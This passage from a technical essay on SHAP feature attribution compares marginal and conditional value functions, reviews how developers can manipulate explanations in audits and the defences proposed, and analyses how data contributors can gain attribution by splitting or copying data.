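The three models agree on every real input, so testing on real inputs cannot distinguish them. If the model's outputs can fall outside 0 to 1, the shares can be any two numbers that add up to 1/2. For example, a = 3 and b = 0 give x₁ a share of 1 and x₂ a share of −1/2.

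Reallocation-proofness does not prevent this. With x₁ as a group of one, replacing f = x₁ with f = x₂ lowers the group's worth, measured from the baseline, from 1/2 to 0, which breaks the axiom's first condition. It also breaks the second, because the outsider x₂ used to contribute nothing to any coalition and now contributes 1/2 to each. If the group consists of both features, both conditions hold, but the axiom protects only the sum of their attributions.

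Conditional SHAP instead averages over realistic inputs only. Everyone with x₁ = 1 also has x₂ = 1, so fixing either feature gives an output of 1. Both features then get a share of 1/4 in all three models. The explanation no longer depends on a and b, but it attributes half of the result to x₂ even when the model is f = x₁, which does not use x₂.

No other attribution method can avoid this choice. Suppose a method uses only the model's outputs on real inputs, produces shares that add up to the total, and gives nothing to a feature the model ignores. It must give (1/2, 0) for f = x₁ and (0, 1/2) for f = x₂. But the two models have identical outputs on real inputs, so the method must also give them identical shares, which is a contradiction.

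Real audits face a similar ambiguity when the auditor cannot query the model and trains a substitute on its recorded outputs. Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, repeated an audit of Amazon's product rankings by the news organisation The Markup. They trained five substitutes, which predicted the rankings with 69 to 72 per cent accuracy. For one random forest, SHAP gave the most weight to whether the brand was Amazon's own, followed by product reviews. For a second random forest with the same 69 per cent accuracy, SHAP ranked the features differently, and a company that disliked the first result could cite this one instead.

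### Whether to credit a feature that the model ignores

Researchers disagree about which of the two value functions is right. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the marginal version and use the equal-features example against the conditional one. They distinguish a person's true features from the values entered into the program. Age and years of work are correlated in the world, but anyone can enter any combination of them. To learn how an input affects the output, one should therefore set that input and let the others vary as they normally do, without adjusting them to fit. This gives the marginal average, which they consider the correct quantity and not just an approximation to the conditional one, and they regard attempts to "improve" on it as misguided.

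The null player axiom does not settle the choice between the marginal and conditional versions. Under the conditional version, x₂ is not a null player even when f = x₁, because learning that x₂ = 1 raises the expected output from 1/2 to 1. The axiom applies to the game, whereas Janzing and colleagues care whether the model depends on the feature. Switching from the marginal to the conditional version also shows that one of the two conditions for reallocation-proofness can fail alone. If the group is x₁ alone, its worth stays at 1/2, so the first condition holds, but x₂'s contribution to the empty coalition rises from 0 to 1/2, so the second fails and x₁ loses half its share.

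Frye and colleagues defend the conditional version. If an applicant's sex can be worked out from the other features, a developer can replace a model that uses sex as an input with one that infers it from those features, and both models will give every real applicant the same result. The marginal version gives sex no credit in the second model. Frye and colleagues demonstrated this by training a neural network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, and then a second network that depended less on the sex input. The two made the same predictions for 98.5 per cent of the data. The marginal Shapley value of sex, averaged over the data, was zero in the second network, while the conditional values were similar for both networks.

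They also tested explanations on data where the right answer was known. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features each and made 1 per cent of them outliers, in which the first five features contradicted the other fifteen. A model identified every outlier correctly, so a good explanation should have given the five largest shares to those five features. The marginal version failed to do this for about a quarter of the outliers when the data had little noise and for two thirds when it had the most. The conditional version failed far less often. The mixing caused the marginal version's failures by turning ordinary points into artificial outliers.

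Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the purpose. For a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change, they prefer the marginal version. They trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and set up to ten of them, in that order, to the average. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. The test favours that ranking by design, however. In a linear model with coefficients βᵢ and background averages μᵢ, the marginal Shapley value is

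$$\phi_i = \beta_i\,(x_i - \mu_i)$$

which is exactly how much the output falls when feature i moves to its average.

Chen and colleagues prefer the conditional version for a biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response. They simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and found that conditional values identified more of the 40. In a third test, they predicted mortality from health-survey data with a model that did not include body mass index. The conditional version still gave body mass index some credit, because body mass index correlates with features the model did use, such as waist circumference. They suggest using this effect to detect models that rely on a sensitive feature through proxies, but add that checking the correlations would also find the proxies.

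An auditor might therefore need both versions. A marginal value concerns whether the program's output changes when someone alters the entry for sex. A conditional value concerns whether knowing a person's sex helps predict the program's output. A developer accused of using sex directly could fairly object to the conditional value as evidence, as could a person harmed through a proxy to the marginal one. *Null importance* (2026) makes the general point that the meaning of a zero Shapley value depends entirely on the value function.

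Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, fault both the marginal and conditional versions of SHAP. Their example is a model with two independent features, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model outputs 1 whenever the first feature is 1. When the first feature is 0, it outputs −1/2 if the second is 0 and 3/2 if the second is 1. For the input (1,1), the first feature alone guarantees the output, yet its SHAP value is 0 and the second feature's is 1/4. The first feature scores 0 because it raises the expected output by 1/4 when added before the second and lowers it by 1/4 when added after, and SHAP averages these changes. Every combination of values is realistic here, and the marginal and conditional versions agree, so restricting queries to realistic inputs would not change the scores. Létoffé and colleagues propose keeping the Shapley formula but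 replacing the value function.

Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) find in *shapr* that almost all the available software computes only marginal values. Their own package estimates conditional values, which requires a further model because nobody knows the true distribution of, say, income among 62-year-olds with 40 years of work and no debts. The software has to estimate that distribution from the training data, either by simulating the missing features or by fitting a regression for each coalition. A variant of SHAP for decision trees aims at conditional values without this step, but Jullum and colleagues say that it is often severely biased. Conditional values therefore don't depend on unrealistic queries, but they do depend on an estimate, and in an audit the developer may supply that estimate or the data for it.

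### Features with zero SHAP values that still matter

In the equal-features example, the marginal version can give x₁ a share of zero, but x₁ isn't needed there, because x₂ alone predicts the output on every real input. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) proves that a worse case is possible, in which a feature has a SHAP value of zero on every real input even though nobody could compute the model's outputs on those inputs without it.

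Scientists commonly average each feature's absolute SHAP values over a dataset and drop the features with the smallest averages. This can remove a feature that affects the model's output. In one counterexample, the model's real inputs lie on a ring in the plane. Its output varies with both coordinates, but the first coordinate's SHAP value is zero everywhere on the ring.

A small table can show the same effect. Suppose a lender works in three regions and offers three products, but only four of the nine region-product combinations occur, each equally often. The table gives the model's risk score for each combination, with those that occur in bold.

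| | Home loan | Car loan | Credit card |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | **0** | 1 | **0** |
| Centre | **1** | −2 | −3 |
| South | −1 | **0** | 3 |

Region affects real customers' scores, since a home loan scores 0 in the north and 1 in the centre. The average score is 0.25. For the home-loan customer in the centre, fixing the region first lowers the expected score from 0.25 to −0.75, a contribution of −1. Fixing the region after the product raises it from 0 to 1, a contribution of +1. The region's SHAP value is the average of these two contributions, which is 0. For the other three real combinations of product and region, both contributions are 0. An auditor who averaged the SHAP values over all the lender's customers would conclude that region does not affect the score.

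If the same model returned 0 for the five combinations that never occur, region would receive 0.5 for the customer in the centre. Moving from that model to the one in the table breaks both conditions for reallocation-proofness, with product as the group and region as the outsider. The worth of product alone, measured from the baseline, changes from 0 to −0.25, and region's two contributions change from 0.25 and 0.75 to −1 and 1.

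Bhattacharjee and colleagues recover a guarantee by computing SHAP values for unrealistic inputs as well. Their extended distribution draws each feature independently at its usual frequencies, so it covers every combination of values that occur separately. They prove that a feature's SHAP value is zero at every point of this larger set if and only if the model's output on the set does not depend on that feature. In the lender's case, the average absolute SHAP value of region over the extended distribution is 0.5 instead of 0. The theorem holds for any fixed function, including one designed to mislead, so a feature that affects real outputs must have a nonzero SHAP value somewhere on the larger set.

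Averages in practice are seldom exactly zero, so a second theorem covers small ones. Suppose the model has d features and outputs between 0 and 1, and feature i's average absolute SHAP value over the extended distribution is at most ε. Then some function g that does not use feature i satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{extended}}\bigl[(f - g)^2\bigr] < d^2 \varepsilon$$

This is a weak guarantee unless ε is tiny. A constant output of 1/2 has a mean squared error of at most 1/4 against any such model, so the bound improves on that only if ε is below 0.0025 with ten features, or below 0.0001 with 50.

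The bound also averages over the extended distribution, in which real inputs may be rare. If ten yes-or-no features always agree and each answer is equally common, real cases make up only about 0.2 per cent of that distribution. A model could depend strongly on a feature in those cases without raising the average much. A large value also doesn't prove that a feature matters for real people. With f = x₁ in the equal-features example, x₁ has a large value, though x₂ could replace it in every real case. The method can show that a feature has little influence on average, but showing that a feature influences real decisions requires further evidence.

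The procedure takes little work because the auditor only has to shuffle each column of the data separately and run the usual software on the shuffled table. A third theorem gives a similar bound for KernelSHAP, the most popular estimation method, with an added term for sampling error. This bound holds even if KernelSHAP approximates the exact SHAP values poorly.

### The choice of background data

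A coalition's worth is an average over the background rows, so changing the rows changes it even if every output of the model stays the same. In the earlier example with two equal features and the model f = x₁, the share of x₁ is 1 − q, where q is the fraction of background rows with the value 1. This share is 1/2 when the two values are equally common and 0.1 when nine rows in ten have the value 1. In the linear formula above, the background affects a feature's attribution only through the average μᵢ, and a feature gets no credit when the applicant's value equals that average.

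Both conditions for reallocation-proofness failed in the earlier lender example, where a new background sample moved all the credit from age to debt. With debt as the group and age as the outsider, debt's worth on its own rose from 0.25 to 1, and age's contributions fell to zero.

Different backgrounds suit different questions. An auditor can reasonably compare a rejected applicant with all applicants or only with those the lender accepted. An auditor concerned with discrimination can explain the outputs for women against a background of men. *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) shows that the averaged attributions then add up to the difference between the two groups' average outputs. It also shows that a company could reduce a sensitive feature's attribution by up to 90 per cent by choosing which background rows to use, without altering the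 model.

The simplest defence is for the auditor to draw the background rows at random from the complete records. The attributions will then vary somewhat from draw to draw. The SHAP explainers that Laberge and colleagues examined also sample at random, using 100 rows when the background dataset has more than that. An auditor can repeat the calculation with several draws and report a confidence interval, but the interval is valid only if the draws are really random and the records are complete.

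The problem remains with conditional values. Taufiq and colleagues find them more sensitive to the distribution of the features, since the estimate of which inputs are realistic comes from the same data. The extended distribution also takes its frequencies from the data, so a value missing from the records will be missing from the shuffled table.

### Removing or replacing suspicious queries

In 2020, Slack and colleagues presented the first attack to exploit SHAP's unrealistic queries. They showed that SHAP could produce harmless-looking explanations for a discriminatory model if the model treated those queries differently from real cases. Such a model changes the sensitive feature's marginal contributions, so it breaks the second condition for reallocation-proofness. Most defences try to restore those contributions by keeping the queries close to real data, an approach Sarpong and Commey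 also recommend.

*Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) presents a test for auditors who can submit queries but see only the model's final decisions. The auditor collects real cases and records the model's decisions on them. For each new query, the test finds the most similar real cases and scores how closely the model's decision agrees with theirs. If SHAP's queries get low scores much more often than real cases do, the auditor has evidence of manipulation. A second procedure discards the low-scoring queries, generates new ones, and repeats this until enough remain to compute an explanation.

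The test was tried on three datasets, covering reoffending (COMPAS), credit in Germany, and crime rates in US communities. For SHAP, it flagged every manipulated model and no honest one at any threshold between 0.00 and 0.12. LIME, another explanation method, fits a simple model around one input. To get the same result for LIME, the threshold had to be between 0.11 and 0.12. An auditor has to set the threshold before knowing which models are honest, so the result for SHAP is more reassuring.

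The next table shows how well SHAP's rankings matched the features the models actually used, measured by rank correlation. Where there are two figures, the researchers tested two manipulated models. Even a perfect explanation would score below 1, because the correct answer only separates used features from unused ones.

| Dataset | Honest model | Manipulated, no defence | Manipulated, with defence |
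|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.29 | 0.24, 0.24 | 0.28, 0.26 |
| German credit | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Communities and crime | 0.08 | 0.07, 0.07 | 0.19, 0.30 |

The defence recovered most or all of the lost accuracy for four of the five manipulated models, but less than half of it for the second COMPAS model. Discarding queries also changes the cooperative game behind the Shapley values, so it could distort sound explanations. Carmichael and Scheirer found that the mean squared difference between defended SHAP explanations and those without an attack was at most 0.02. On the COMPAS data, the test for suspicious answers worked almost as well with a tenth of the real cases. But the models in these experiments followed simple rules based on one or two features, and the manipulation was always of the same type. A model with complicated but honest behaviour could more often give answers that differ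 from its answers to neighbouring inputs.

Carmichael and Scheirer also review earlier defences that generate more realistic queries. Neighbourhood SHAP draws its background from people who resemble the applicant. It weakened the attack, although they consider its effect on explanation quality unclear. A variant of LIME achieves something similar but needs an expert to specify which combinations of features are possible.

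Taufiq and colleagues built the restriction into the value function. Their method, ManifoldShap, fixes the applicant's features as the marginal version does, but averages only over the mixtures that fall in a set Z of realistic inputs:

$$v(S) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\,\mathbf{1}\{(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \in Z\}\bigr]}{P\bigl((x_S, X_{\bar S}) \in Z\bigr)}$$

"Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values" proves that changes to the model outside Z, the set of inputs treated as realistic, cannot affect ManifoldShap's attributions. It also reports that these attributions depend less on the feature distribution than conditional values do. But in the example with two equal features, only (0,0) and (1,1) are realistic, so ManifoldShap also gives 1/4 to each feature, including the one the model ignores. The auditor must train a classifier to identify the inputs in Z, and a developer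 who controls that classifier can choose which of the model's answers affect the attributions.

In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) combined two explanations instead of changing the queries. They multiplied each feature's SHAP value by its LIME value, reasoning that the two methods fail under different conditions. On the COMPAS data, the accuracy of the combined explanation stayed above 0.8 until the manipulated model could recognise artificial queries with an F1 score of about 0.75, where 1 is perfect recognition, and then declined gradually. SHAP alone began to fail at an F1 score of around 0.5. Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test a model designed to deceive the combination, so the comparison favours their method. The products also no longer add up to the model's output, so the combined explanation loses efficiency and the guarantees that depend on it.

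### Explanations from recorded decisions

Rule of Thumb, the method that Rawal and colleagues introduced in 2026, makes no new queries. It starts from a log of real cases and the system's outputs for them, and it fits one formula that predicts the output from whichever features happen to be available:

$$C(x) \approx F\Bigl(G + \sum_{j \in J} f_j(x_j)\Bigr)$$

Here C is the audited system, J is a random subset of the features, G is the best guess with no information about the person, and F converts the sum into a probability where necessary. The software repeatedly hides random features during fitting, so each fⱼ comes to estimate the importance of feature j, which is how much its value should change the prediction on average.

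Rawal and colleagues tested Rule of Thumb on ten manipulated models for credit scoring and criminal justice, each of which relied on race or gender but was designed to make explanations point to an irrelevant feature. Rule of Thumb ranked the sensitive feature first in more than 89 per cent of explanations in every test, and in all explanations in six tests. SHAP and LIME did so in at most 5 per cent, with one exception, where they still ranked the irrelevant feature first more often than the sensitive one. The manipulation relied on answering artificial queries differently, so it could not work against a method that makes no such queries. The tests did not include a developer who had prepared for Rule of Thumb.

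The method also suits the access that regulators may have. Rawal and colleagues interpret Article 74 of the EU AI Act as letting authorities obtain test data and the corresponding outputs, but not always letting them run a system on new inputs. In their audit of Amazon, Rule of Thumb needed no substitute model. Like SHAP, it gave the most weight to whether the brand was Amazon's. It also showed that products sold by Amazon ranked differently from those of other sellers, a difference that the SHAP analysis of the substitute models did not detect.

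Rule of Thumb measures how well a feature predicts the output, so it shares the main drawback of conditional values. It gives two features that are always equal the same score, even if the system uses only one. It is not a Shapley value, so neither marginality nor reallocation-proofness applies to it. Its results also depend on the log, so a developer could distort them without any artificial queries by editing the recorded outputs or leaving out inconvenient cases, unless the auditor could confirm, for example with a cryptographic proof, that the deployed model produced the recorded outputs.

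## How the choice of feature representation moves credit

Every attribution depends on what the developer counts as a single feature, even when the model outputs are truthful and the log is complete. A developer can encode age as a number of years, one of five brackets, or five yes-or-no columns. Each encoding gives the Shapley formula different players or different values.

### Splitting one feature into several columns

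Suppose a linear credit model gives an applicant's age a SHAP value of 1.0 and the applicant's debts 0.6, so age ranks first. The developer then stores age in two identical columns and has the model use their average, which changes no predictions. Each column has half the original coefficient, so each has a SHAP value of 0.5. Debts now rank first with 0.6, and a notice that gives only the main reason for a rejection would name debts instead of age.

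The Shapley axioms don't prevent this. The shares still add up to 1.6, as efficiency requires, and symmetry forces the two identical columns to split the credit equally.

Real datasets contain similar duplicates. UCI Adult, a widely used extract from the 1994 US census, records education both as a category and as a number. Patel (2026) deleted the numeric column before comparing explanations in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, because keeping both columns would have split one piece of information between two features.

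Developers often one-hot encode categorical features, giving each category its own column containing 1 or 0. In Patel's data this turns 12 features into 106 columns, and occupation alone would receive 15 separate attributions. Hwang and colleagues point out that even a yes-or-no feature can produce two columns. An explanation may then credit a non-smoker's low predicted risk of lung cancer both to "smoker = no" being 1 and to "smoker = yes" being 0. If SHAP treats the two columns as separate players, some of its mixed inputs describe a person who is both a smoker and a non-smoker, or neither.

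### Age brackets and merged racial categories

Hwang and colleagues measured the effect of such choices on American Community Survey records from Virginia in 2018. They used one dataset of 46,144 people to predict whether each earns more than $50,000, and another of 25,524 people to predict whether each has public health insurance. They built the models with XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees.

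In some experiments they kept the trained model fixed and changed only the data that SHAP received. For one person in the income data, exact age had a SHAP value of 0.99. They then grouped ages into 12 equal-width brackets and replaced each age with its bracket's median. The SHAP value of age fell to 0.37 and its rank among the features fell from first to fifth, while the explanation still pointed to the same predicted outcome.

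In other experiments they retrained the model on the bracketed ages. For some people, age moved by as many as 20 places in the ranking, and where it had ranked first it frequently dropped three to five places. The income data have only eight features, so age could move 20 places only if the one-hot columns were counted separately. Age also received higher SHAP values on average when the brackets were narrower.

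The retrained models are weaker evidence of a misleading explanation than the fixed model is. A model that receives only wide age brackets cannot distinguish a 30-year-old from a 40-year-old in the same bracket, so a lower SHAP value for age may describe that model correctly. The fixed model made its original predictions from exact ages, so the bracketed explanation describes inputs it did not use.

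The importance of race was similarly sensitive to how its categories were grouped. Hwang and colleagues started from four categories (White, Black, Asian and Other) and tried several ways of merging them. In the insurance data, putting White and Black people into one category brought the importance of race close to zero, even though the model stayed the same. They suspect that being White is a strong signal for the model and that merging the categories dilutes it.

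One measure of how far the altered explanations departed from the model is whether each one's SHAP values still added up to the outcome the model originally predicted. When racial categories were merged, about 98 per cent or more of the explanations passed this check in every test. The next table gives the results for age, using bracket boundaries chosen to make age look less important.

| Number of age brackets | Income data | Insurance data |
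|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88.6% | 94.4% |
| 3 | 91.4% | 96.0% |
| 5 | 93.2% | 96.9% |
| 7 | 94.6% | 97.4% |

An auditor with the original decisions could therefore catch some of the altered explanations, but at most about one in nine. The check covers only the yes-or-no outcome, so a predicted probability could change considerably and still pass.

### Separating the effect of brackets from noise

KernelSHAP samples coalitions, so its results vary slightly from run to run even when nothing else changes. Patel first measured this variation, then tested whether age brackets changed the explanations by more. The model was a fixed random forest trained on the census data, and Patel grouped ages into 3, 5 or 10 brackets, either of equal width or with roughly equal numbers of people. Patel used both KernelSHAP and LIME to explain the predictions for the same 120 people under every condition, repeating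 each calculation with different random seeds.

The SHAP value of age changed by more than the noise in all six conditions. The median change ranged from 2.4 times the noise with ten equally filled brackets to 59 times with three equally wide ones. For LIME, the change exceeded the noise in only two conditions, both with three brackets. But LIME's results also varied more between identical runs, which could hide a real effect, so this doesn't make it the safer choice.

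Replacing exact ages with brackets changed the predicted class for only 0.8 to 5.8 per cent of people, depending on the brackets. The model's accuracy on new data, measured by the area under the ROC curve, never fell below 0.9097, compared with 0.9138 for exact ages. But between 45 and 94 per cent of people kept the same predicted class while their SHAP value for age changed by an amount larger than 95 per cent of the noise measurements.

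These changes were large relative to the noise, but the biggest median change was only 0.0215, or about two percentage points of predicted probability. Rankings hardly moved either. The median rank correlation between the original and bracketed explanations was at least 0.979, and in the median case the top three features stayed the same. Hwang and colleagues found shifts of up to 20 places, but those were extreme cases, so they are compatible with Patel's medians. Patel's ranking also had only 12 places, because Patel kept each categorical feature whole for the explanation.

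Patel proves that putting an age-bracketing step in front of a fixed model gives the same KernelSHAP attributions as explaining the original model with the applicant's age and the background ages already rounded. Each mixed input takes its age from either the applicant or a background row, so rounding before or after mixing gives the same result.

Suppose a linear model adds 0.02 to a credit score for each year of age, the applicant is 30, and the background ages are 30, 40, 50 and 60, which average 45. The SHAP value of age is 0.02 × (30 − 45) = −0.30. If the developer replaces ages under 45 with 35 and the others with 55, the background average is still 45, but the applicant now counts as 35 and the SHAP value becomes −0.20. The score also rises by 0.10. If it goes from 0.3 to 0.4 and the lender rejects anything below 0.5, the applicant is rejected either way, so detecting the change requires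 comparing scores rather than decisions.

Rounding an age is one of many small changes to a person's data that can alter an explanation. In *Assessing Explanation Fragility of SHAP using Counterfactuals*, Käsbohrer, Mair and Jiang (2026) compare people in four fairness datasets with their nearest plausible alternatives and warn that small, realistic changes can shift SHAP values substantially. A shift after grouping ages into brackets therefore doesn't show that the developer chose the brackets to mislead.

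### Correlated features and retrained models

Patel held the model fixed, but developers retrain models regularly. When two features carry nearly the same information, training can make a model rely mainly on either one. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of such features can have all three of these properties:

- it is faithful, meaning that it agrees with the order of importance in each model;
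- it is stable, meaning that it stays the same for every model the training process might produce;
- it is complete, meaning that it decides which of any two features ranks higher.

The theorem assumes that for any two features in a correlated group, the training process can produce one model in which the first is more important and another in which the second is. The earlier models f = x₁ and f = x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are always equal, are such a pair. A complete ranking must put one feature first, and if it is stable, it puts the same feature first for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of them.

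Suppose two correlated features are about equally important on average, but one is a proxy for race and the other is innocuous. Caraker and colleagues conclude that a fairness auditor who examines a single trained model has about a one-in-two chance of finding the proxy more important. They call this "a coin flip", because two auditors who examined separately trained models could reach opposite conclusions.

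How often correlated features swap places across retrained models depends on more than the strength of their correlation. In the breast-cancer data, two measurements of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places 48 per cent of the time. Another pair with a correlation of 0.82 swapped only 2 per cent of the time, because one feature was clearly more important. Loan data from Lending Club had no unstable pairs, although borrowers' age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86.

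Each feature is equally likely to rank above the other only if the two are equally important on average. By the paper's formula, if the gap in average importance equals one standard deviation of the difference across training runs, the less important feature ranks higher in about 16 per cent of runs. The ranking can also change between runs only if training is random. When XGBoost used all the rows and columns for every tree, 50 different seeds gave identical rankings.

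Where the conditions hold, people can receive different explanations for the same refusal. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated income features, such as salary and bonus, and trained 25 models. For 43.2 per cent of the 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason given would have depended on which model produced the explanation. They also surveyed 77 public datasets and found at least one unstable pair of features in 68 per cent. They counted a pair as unstable if more than a tenth of the models ordered the two features differently from the majority.

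Their remedy, DASH, trains many models with different seeds, averages each feature's importance across them, and reports a tie where the order remains uncertain. On simulated data, using 25 models cut the rate at which correlated features swapped places from 16–19 per cent to below 4 per cent. The order of the two tumour measurements still flipped 29.8 per cent of the time with 25 models, and the paper's formula suggests that about 120 would be needed.

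A rejected applicant was assessed by one deployed model, and that model's SHAP ranking doesn't change if the developer later trains others. If the deployed model relies heavily on a proxy for race and most alternative models don't, averaging across the ensemble would make the proxy look less important than it was in the applicant's case. When the task is to examine a specific model, Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting that model's values with a warning about instability. An ensemble is more useful for checking whether the developer's whole training process tends to favour a proxy, but the auditor then needs the training data and code as well as the finished model.

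### The pharmaceutical company's treatment features

Basteck and Huettner argue that, under reallocation-proofness, a pharmaceutical company cannot increase the total credit of its treatment features through feature engineering that "merely" shifts worth between them. Whether a real change of representation only shifts worth in this way depends on how the model combines treatments with other features.

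Suppose a patient's predicted health improves by 12 points if the patient receives a drug and is overweight, and doesn't change otherwise. The trial data have two columns for the drug, "prescribed" and "taken", which are identical because every patient followed the prescription. The company can build four models that use these columns differently but make the same prediction for every patient in the trial. The table gives the SHAP values for an overweight patient who took the drug. The only background row is a patient who is not overweight and did not receive the drug.

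| How the model uses the drug columns | Prescribed | Taken | Weight | Treatment total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads "prescribed" only | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Averages the two | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Requires both | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Accepts either | 2 | 2 | 8 | 4 |

Moving from the first model to the third raises the treatments' share of the credit from a half to two thirds. The axiom's first condition holds because, in all four models, the two drug columns together add nothing without weight. The second condition fails because weight adds 12 points in the first model once "prescribed" is present, but adds nothing in the third until "taken" is present too. The second model also breaks this condition, although its treatment total happens to stay at 6.

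The axiom does keep the total fixed if the drug helps everyone equally. If the drug adds 12 points regardless of weight, and weight has a separate effect, weight contributes the same amount to every coalition in all four models. The treatments then receive 12 in total, however the model uses their columns. More generally, both conditions hold for SHAP's marginal version if the model adds the treatments' effect to the effect of everything else and the change of representation leaves predictions for real patients unchanged.

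Basteck and Huettner's example uses an XGBoost model. If each of its trees makes only one split, the model adds up the effects of single features, before any conversion to a probability. Deeper trees can combine features, and a medical model often should, because a treatment may work better for some patients than for others. When a model combines features, the axiom's protection depends on details of the representation that can't be inferred from the predictions for real patients.

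Other common changes break the first condition. If the company replaces exact doses with "low" and "high" but keeps the model fixed, the drug's own worth changes for any patient whose prediction changes with the rounded dose. Retraining can change both the treatments' worth and the contributions of the other features. Basteck and Huettner's claim is correct for the changes it describes, but many common kinds of feature engineering also alter synergies with other features.

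The same problem affects protected features in a discrimination audit. The weight column is identical in all four models, yet weight's share ranges from 4 to 8. If a lender's model combines age with income, representing income differently could change age's share, even if the auditor has checked that nobody altered the age column.

### Grouping columns and fixing the representation

A simple response is to add up the shares of columns that belong together. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) does this to summarise features such as thousands of gene measurements. The sums preserve efficiency if every feature belongs to exactly one group. Adding the shares solves the problem in the opening example, because the two age columns together receive 1.0 again and rank above debts. Hwang and colleagues likewise add up the shares of the one-hot columns to estimate the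 total effect of race.

But the treatment totals in the table are also sums, and they range from 4 to 8. Splitting a feature into columns creates more coalitions, including some that contain only part of the feature's columns. *The Shapley Value of coalition of variables provides better explanations* (2021) and *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (2021) show that the sum for a category's encoded columns generally differs from the Shapley value of the original category. Treating all of its columns as one player recovers the original value.

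Grouping the columns before the calculation therefore protects better than adding up their shares afterwards. If "prescribed" and "taken" form one player, SHAP always takes both values from the same patient, so it never creates a patient who took a drug without a prescription. SHAP then assigns 6 to the drug and 6 to weight for all four models. *groupShapley* (2021) proves that the two methods agree if the model consists of separate functions for each group and the groups are statistically independent. For the marginal version of SHAP, the first condition is enough.

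The choice of groups still affects the result. Suppose a drug, a diet and a patient's weight produce 12 points of improvement, but only when all three are combined. If they are three separate players, each gets 4 points, so the drug and diet together get 8. If the drug and diet are grouped as one player, they get 6 and weight gets 6. Both results are valid, so a company that chose the groups after seeing the results could pick the grouping it preferred.

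An auditor can limit this freedom by fixing in advance which features receive credit and explaining the whole system, starting from the original records. The software then treats bracketing and encoding as parts of the model. Patel's experiment handled categories this way, giving SHAP 12 features while the random forest received 106 columns. The explanation will reflect age brackets if the lender's deployed model uses them. A lender whose model uses exact ages cannot switch to brackets just for the explanation, provided the auditor checks that the system being explained is the one that made the decisions.

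This requires more access than auditors may have. Hwang and colleagues envisage an audit in which the auditor receives only data the developer has already processed. They recommend extending audits to cover data-engineering decisions but don't develop a technical defence.

Original records can also split one underlying quantity across several columns. Caraker and colleagues use credit-card data from Taiwan that contain six monthly bills for each customer, and the correlations between these bills reach 0.95. If the auditor kept the columns as the bank stored them, "recent bills" would take six places in the ranking. The auditor could instead define the bills as one feature before seeing any attributions, but would have to make the same judgement about income, savings and every other set of related columns.

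## Data contributors who split or copy their data

An auditor who treats six monthly bills as one feature is choosing the players, but in a data market the contributors can choose them. A clinic can upload all its records from one account or split them equally among three. The developer trains the same model and the buyer pays the same price either way, but the Shapley formula divides that price among a different set of players.

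Neither marginality nor Basteck and Huettner's reallocation-proofness axiom covers this change directly, because both compare games with the same players. An auditor can give the two games the same players by adding an empty account to the honest game. The empty account contributes nothing, so it receives nothing and leaves every other share unchanged. The clinic's accounts then form a group that moves worth between its members. Reallocation-proofness keeps the group's total unchanged if all outsiders contribute the same amounts as before. That condition holds if the clinic's data neither gain nor lose value from being combined with anyone else's. It generally fails otherwise, which matters because data markets exist to combine data from different contributors.

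### One contributor under two names

*Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) gives a minimal example of a false-name split, in which one contributor enters the game under several identities. Contributors A and B hold datasets that are worth 0 separately and 1 together, so each contributor receives 1/2. A then splits its data between two accounts so that the model needs both parts as well as B's data. The game now has three equally indispensable players, who receive 1/3 each, so A collects 2/3.

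A gains because the members of a coalition split its dividend equally, and A now supplies two of the three members. Burnat and Davidson expect such complementary data to be common in machine learning, for instance when one contributor owns two rare classes of examples or both halves of a set of translations.

More generally, suppose n contributors are all indispensable and one of them splits into k accounts that are all indispensable too. That contributor's share rises from 1/n to k/(n + k − 1), so the split multiplies the payment by

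$$G = \frac{nk}{n+k-1}$$

With two contributors and two accounts, G is 4/3. With ten contributors and two accounts, it is about 1.82. As the number of contributors grows, G approaches k, the number of accounts.

Each extra account adds less than the one before. In the two-contributor example, A's second account adds 1/6 of the price, the third 1/12 and the fourth 1/20. If A had to pay a fee of a tenth of the price for each extra account, A would stop at two accounts in total. A fee can limit the number of extra accounts, but it has to exceed the gain from the second account to prevent them altogether.

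The three clinics from the earlier examples are less dependent on one another, but a clinic still gains by splitting its data. Suppose clinic A divides its records between two accounts, and neither half is useful without the other. Every dividend that used to require A now requires both accounts. A could instead upload all its records twice, under two names, in a market where the duplicates don't change the trained model.

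| Payments in thousands of dollars | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One account each | 20 | 20 | 8 |
| A uses two accounts, both needed | 25 | 17.5 | 5.5 |
| A uploads the same records twice | 15 | 22.5 | 10.5 |

Copying costs A money here because its records are valuable mostly in combination with those of B and C. Once two accounts can supply the same records, neither account is essential, so B and C receive a larger share of the combined value.

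Copying raises a contributor's share when contributors can replace one another. If any single dataset is enough to train the model and further data add nothing, n contributors receive 1/n each. A contributor who enters the same data under k names then collects k/(n + k − 1), the same share as from splitting a dataset into k parts when the model needs all the data. Real training data usually fall between these extremes. A contributor may not know which case applies, but can guess from whether other people hold similar data.

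### Splitting and merging in earlier economics

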